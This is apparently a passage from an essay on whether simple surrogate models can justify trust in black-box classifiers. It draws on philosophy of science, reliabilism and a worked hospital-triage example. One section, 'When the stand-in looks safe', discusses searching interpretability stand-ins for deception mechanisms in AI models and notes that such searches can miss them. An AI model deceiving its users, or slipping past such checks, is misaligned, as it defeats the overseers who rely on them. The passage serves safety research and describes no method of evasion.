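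The larger reason is that the studies measure different things. Suppose a film review contains the words "excellent" and "superb". One model gives them weights of 3 and 1, another gives them weights of 1 and 3, and both classify the review as positive if the remaining weights add up to at least 1. The two models give the same answer whether one word, both or neither is removed, so an explanation of either model predicts the other's answers perfectly. By Liu and colleagues' measure, either model is a perfect substitute for the other, but Chlenski and colleagues' measure would show that they rely most on different words.

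A screened stand-in is therefore suitable for tasks that depend mainly on predicting outputs. Liu and colleagues used one to find misleading examples that they had planted in GPT-4o's instructions. Removing the examples identified by the stand-in's explanation brought GPT-4o's accuracy on short reviews to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanation and 87.1% after removing examples at random. The same result would be weak evidence that a particular sentence was the reason for GPT-4o's decision about someone. To support that claim, the screen would have to compare the effects of individual sentences.

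### When the stand-in looks safe

The most serious use of a stand-in is to look for dangerous mechanisms, such as one that makes a model deceive its users. But a stand-in can match the original model's outputs without matching its internal steps, so it may contain features and circuits that the original lacks and omit some of the original's mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls this the proxy fidelity problem.

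These two errors have different consequences. If researchers find a suspicious mechanism in a stand-in, they can often test for it in the original, for example by giving the original an input that should trigger it. A false alarm then wastes some of their time. If they find nothing, they don't know which input to try. A mechanism they missed could lie in the part of the activations the sparse features failed to rebuild, or it could operate only on inputs nobody tested.

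Barez and colleagues suggest checking a stand-in with interchange interventions. A researcher takes an internal value from a run on one input, inserts it into a run on another, and sees whether the stand-in and the original respond the same way. This tests the steps of the computation as well as the final output, but it requires access to the original's internals. They also see promise in developing a theory that bounds how much the two computations can differ when the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones, but nobody has done this yet.

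Until then, they argue, researchers who find no deception mechanism in a stand-in can say only that they did not find one there, and cannot clear the original model. They recommend reporting how much of the network the search covered. If a search covered only the connections with the top 10% of importance scores, for example, the researchers should report that they found no deception circuit among those connections, not that the model has none.

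## Does a close match justify trust in the complex model?

An equivalence test can show that the black box nearly always agrees with the rule. Justifying trust in the black box also requires a reason to think that whatever makes the rule acceptable makes the black box acceptable too. Philosophers of science have looked for such a reason in how scientists use simplified models and in how people come to rely on instruments they don't understand.

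### Surrogates as idealised models

Writing about medical AI in 2021, Babic and colleagues called the apparent advantage of surrogates "fool's gold". A surrogate reaches its answers differently from the black box, so in their view it offers a rationalisation and a false impression of understanding. Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) defends surrogates against this objection.

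Fleisher grants that surrogates work differently from black boxes and match them imperfectly, but argues that people can still learn much from them. Good scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules never interact, which is false of every real gas, yet its predictions are roughly right under many conditions, and learning it helps students understand gases better. A model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. It still helps explain how sharing could evolve, since bats that feed each other do better in the long run.

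Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and Fleisher finds three of their benefits in LIME. Its linear formulas are simple enough to work out by hand. They give unimportant features a weight of exactly zero, which may be false but makes clear that those features hardly matter. They also cover only small changes to the input, the kind a refused loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

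This defence is about understanding a black box, which is different from approving of it. For example, an engineer can use an idealised model to understand why a bridge will collapse. The comparison with physics is also limited, because physicists know when the gas law fails and have a more accurate equation for those conditions, whereas the hospital has to find out from data where its rule fails. Fleisher accepts that surrogates need supporting evidence like any other scientific model, and that many current ones may lack it, because LIME and SHAP often attribute the same decision to different features.

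Misleading surrogates can seem to have the same three benefits. The surrogate that hid a bail model's use of race was short and readable, and it drew attention to facts that readers found acceptable. Fleisher treats these benefits only as fallible signs of a good idealisation. If a lender says it refused an applicant because of low income, that explanation also has to be true, so a surrogate that gives the real reason a weight of zero fails however simple it is.

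Mittelstadt and colleagues noticed the same resemblance to scientific models in 2019 and drew the opposite conclusion, that most surrogates cannot provide understanding. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that scientists have not historically required their models to be strictly true, and tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

### Surrogates as practical tools

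Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares the simplest surrogates, such as short rule lists and small trees, with the toy models that scientists use to study complicated phenomena. The paper concludes that these surrogates are not idealisations of either standard kind:

- **Galilean idealisations** are distortions that scientists accept because the full problem is too hard for now, and hope to remove later. Removing every distortion from a surrogate would just give back the black box.
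- **Aristotelian idealisations** keep only the true causes that make a difference. Many different surrogates can match a black box equally well, so none of them can claim to have isolated those causes.

Páez argues that a surrogate's value is practical. It represents the black box because someone uses it that way for a purpose, and it succeeds if it helps that person use the black box and work out what would change its output. It has to approximate the black box reasonably well, and its builders have to test whether the intended users understand it. Researchers often skip this testing. Páez cites a survey of papers evaluating counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different answer. Only 36 of the 117 papers included user studies.

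On this view, the agreement test supports only the conclusion that people can use the rule to predict the black box's output. One of the paper's examples is a small decision tree that imitates a model of diabetes risk. A patient can see from the tree that lower cholesterol and less smoking would together change her classification. But Páez acknowledges that surrogates do not supply the causal information needed to tell whether these changes would lower her risk of diabetes.

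### Trust in a reliable process

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) develop computational reliabilism, a theory of when to trust computer simulations that have too many steps for anyone to check. The theory holds that a belief based on a simulation's result is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a reliable espresso machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good.

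Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program and comparing its results with measurements, from comparing different models, from a record of past successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider the first source strong and expert knowledge alone rather weak. They also require reasons to think that each source is itself reliable.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence for reliability into three types: technical performance, connection to scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by wider communities. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and the chapter leaves open how to weigh the indicators against each other. Durán classes LIME with a rival approach that seeks justification inside the algorithm. But a reliabilist could count a surrogate test as one indicator among several. *Epistemology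 gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats evidence that people and AI systems perform better together in this way.

A surrogate test is much weaker evidence than a comparison of different models, though the two may look alike. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one following individual people and the other whole populations. When models with different structures give the same result, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either.

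Suppose two models each give the right yes-or-no answer for 90% of patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right about 81% of patients and both are wrong about 1%, so when they agree, they are right 81/82 of the time, or about 99%. If the second model is a perfect copy of the first, they always agree and are still right only 90% of the time. When a model is built to imitate the black box, agreement between the two mainly shows that the imitation worked. The doctor's rule would count as separate evidence if the doctor had written it from medical knowledge without seeing the black box's answers. Even then, the two models might share mistakes, for example if both relied on the same faulty thermometer.

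Durán uses a notorious face classifier to argue that good technical performance is not enough to justify trusting a model. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. Given one photograph from each group, it could tell which was which about 95% of the time. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing its verdicts, because nothing connects them to what is known about the causes of crime. A surrogate could match this network closely without making it any more credible. The surrogate might still help by showing criminologists that the network relied on something like the curve of a mouth.

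The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues against reliabilism that one grave error can undermine a claim to reliability, even if such errors are rare. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after its first launch because guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not store the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The same objection applies to an average rate of agreement between the simple model and the black box, which counts a fatal disagreement and a trivial one equally.

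Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that after a grave error, people should find what evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and revise their claim of reliability accordingly. They should first run the algorithm again, because an error that does not recur may be bad luck. Rerunning it helps little if the black box always gives the same output for the same input, because it will repeat any mistake it has learned. If the hospital's black box missed a patient with sepsis, the hospital might have to restrict its claim of reliability to patients without suspected sepsis.

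Other critics doubt that reliability is enough. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions whether good practices pass their credibility on to the results, and whether anyone can establish a tool's reliability without considering its internal features. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model can still fail to give people knowledge, and compares such cases to justified beliefs that are true only by luck.

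*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with a model. Reliabilism seems to imply that the doctor should follow whichever of the two is more reliable, but the paper argues that the theory cannot yet settle such conflicts. The hospital has a similar problem with the 30 patients on whom its two models disagree. A black box that is right about 96% of all patients could still be wrong about 20 of those 30.

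### Using the simple model instead

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who reanalysed COMPAS's scores, argued in 2019 that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan quotes Rudin's claim that explanations of such models "must be wrong". By this argument, if a simple model always agrees with the black box, people should use the simple model instead. If the two sometimes differ, the simple model misdescribes the black box in those cases and so can't explain them, even though they are where an explanation matters most.

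Fleisher accepts the first half, since a readable model that matched the black box perfectly would be just as accurate, making the black box unnecessary. The second half applies to the hospital, where the black box flags 15 patients whom the rule does not. These are more than a third of the black box's flags, and the rule provides no reason for any of them. It may still provide useful information about the 25 patients whom both models flag.

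Rudin proposes building a readable model from real outcomes instead. Such a model can do better than a surrogate because it does not have to copy the black box's mistakes. Páez describes a checklist that Jung and colleagues built from 165,000 judicial decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. It used only age and earlier failures to appear in court, but performed about as well as random forests with 64 features. The same method was competitive with black boxes in 22 other areas.

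A readable model is not always good enough. The diabetes tree performed worse than the random forest it imitated, and for medical insurance costs even a linear formula fitted to the real costs was less accurate than a neural network. Fleisher notes that many developers see a large advantage for neural networks in translation and image recognition. Whether a readable model can replace the black box therefore depends on the task. Finding out requires building the best readable model possible and comparing it with the black box on real outcomes, even if a surrogate already matches the black box closely.

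### Testing the black box directly

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people can judge whether to trust a model without insight into how it works, as long as they can run it at will. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen asks people to state what they trust the model to do, on which population, and what counts as success. With enough cases from that population, they can test whether the model succeeds.

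If outcomes are available, testing the black box directly against them usually gives a tighter limit on its error rate than going through a surrogate. Suppose the hospital finds that the black box is wrong about 40 of its 1,000 patients. The exact binomial method gives a 95% upper limit of about 5.2% on its error rate. If the hospital instead knew only that the surrogate is wrong about exactly 4% of patients and disagrees with the black box on at most 4.05%, the black box's error rate could be as high as 8.05%.

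People can run a model as often as they like and still lack the correct answers to check its outputs against. Shen acknowledges that direct testing can take enormous effort, and that people have to rely on indirect evidence when they can't sample the relevant population or define the task precisely. In those cases, understanding how a model works can reduce the data needed and help with goals that people have not fully specified. But people must then decide whether to trust the explanation, and an agreement test solves only part of that problem.

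### Replies on behalf of surrogates

**Outcomes may be missing or years away.** Nobody can fully check a prediction of death within ten years until ten years have passed. If doctors treat every flagged patient, they never learn what would have happened without treatment. Researchers can use a surrogate whose accuracy is known from earlier studies to estimate a bound on the black box's error rate without waiting for these outcomes.

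A hospital may be able to test the black box's accuracy on patient records from ten years ago, because it already knows those patients' outcomes. The records must contain the black box's inputs, and the developers must not have trained the model on those records. If the hospital has no such records and nobody knows how accurate the surrogate is, agreement between the two models provides no evidence about the accuracy of either.

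**Reading a rule can reveal properties that sampling can't establish.** A doctor can see that the three-question rule never uses a patient's sex, and that changing an answer from no to yes never removes a flag. Both are true for every possible patient, which no sample could show about the black box. Simple rules generally have this advantage, but it extends to the black box only if someone proves that the two models are identical or that the largest gap between them is small enough. It is therefore mainly a reason to use the rule in place of the black box, as Rudin recommends.

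If the hospital keeps the black box, it can still use the rule to decide what to test. Shen mentions an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons in the pictures. Someone who suspects this can run the classifier on pictures of spoons without sauce.

**The complex model may be better on the few cases where the two differ.** This was true of the insurance network but not of most of the psychologists in Goldberg's study. Where it is true, the black box is worth keeping because of answers that the rule does not reproduce, so the doctors' approval of the rule is no reason to trust those answers.

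**The surrogate can mark which cases need review.** If a doctor reviews every patient on whom the models disagree and always reaches the right answer $y$, the only mistakes left are those that both models make:

$$P(\text{error after review}) = P(g \ne y,\ h \ne y) \le \min\big(P(g \ne y),\, P(h \ne y)\big)$$

When two yes-or-no models disagree about a case, one of them must be wrong, so comparing them can expose mistakes they don't share. A surrogate is poorly suited to this because it is built to agree with the black box. The better it copies the black box's mistakes, the fewer of them it exposes, and a perfect copy exposes none. A model built separately, using real outcomes, might expose more.

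### What the hospital manager can conclude

Suppose the doctors accept the three-question rule and the ward can review 70 of every 1,000 patients. The manager can conclude that the two models disagree on at most about 4% of patients and that the ward can handle the black box's flags. But nobody knows yet which patients needed urgent review, so the manager can't tell which model is more accurate, or whether either is accurate enough. The manager therefore should not let the black box replace the ward's existing checks.

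The safest choice is to add a review for every patient whom either model flags. In the sample, that is 25 + 15 + 15 = 55 patients. The 95% upper limit on the share of such patients is about 6.8%, just within the ward's capacity, although an unusually busy period could exceed it. This policy finds at least as many urgent patients as either model alone. It requires 15 more reviews per 1,000 patients than using one model, and nurses have to ask every patient the three questions. The doctors also learn whether each disputed patient needed the review, which supplies some of the missing data.

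Suppose the reviews of the 30 disputed patients give these results:

| | Needed urgent review | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the black box flags | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Only the rule flags | 4 | 11 | 15 |

The black box was right about 20 of these patients (the 9 it rightly flagged and the 11 it rightly did not), and the rule was right about the other 10. This split suggests the black box is the better model but is not statistically significant. If the black box really is right in two-thirds of disputes, the manager needs about 70 disputed patients for an 80% chance of a significant result. At 30 disputed patients per 1,000, that requires about 2,300 patients in all.

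The manager does not have to choose between the models, however:

| Policy for the disputed patients | Reviews | Urgent patients found | Urgent patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the black box | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Follow the rule | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| Review if either model flags | 30 | 13 | 0 |

Adding the rule's flags to the black box's leads to 15 more reviews, of which four find urgent patients and 11 are unnecessary. On these figures, the manager should keep both models if missing one urgent patient is worse than about three unnecessary reviews. The estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of extra reviews that find an urgent patient runs from about 8% to 55%.

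If each model had been right about 15 of the disputed patients, the manager would have no evidence that the black box is more accurate. It would then be reasonable to follow Rudin's advice and use the readable model, unless the nurses' time costs more than the black box does. If the rule had been right about 20, the case for replacing the black box would be stronger.

The 30 disputed patients provide no information about the 945 whom neither model flagged. The manager could have doctors follow up a random 300 of those 945. If none of the 300 needed urgent review, the 95% upper limit on the share of the 945 who did would be about 1%, or roughly nine patients. That might be too many for a ward with only a few dozen urgent patients. If the doctors accept the rule because it never misses sepsis, the manager also has to run the black box on past sepsis cases, and neither this check nor the follow-up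 uses the surrogate.
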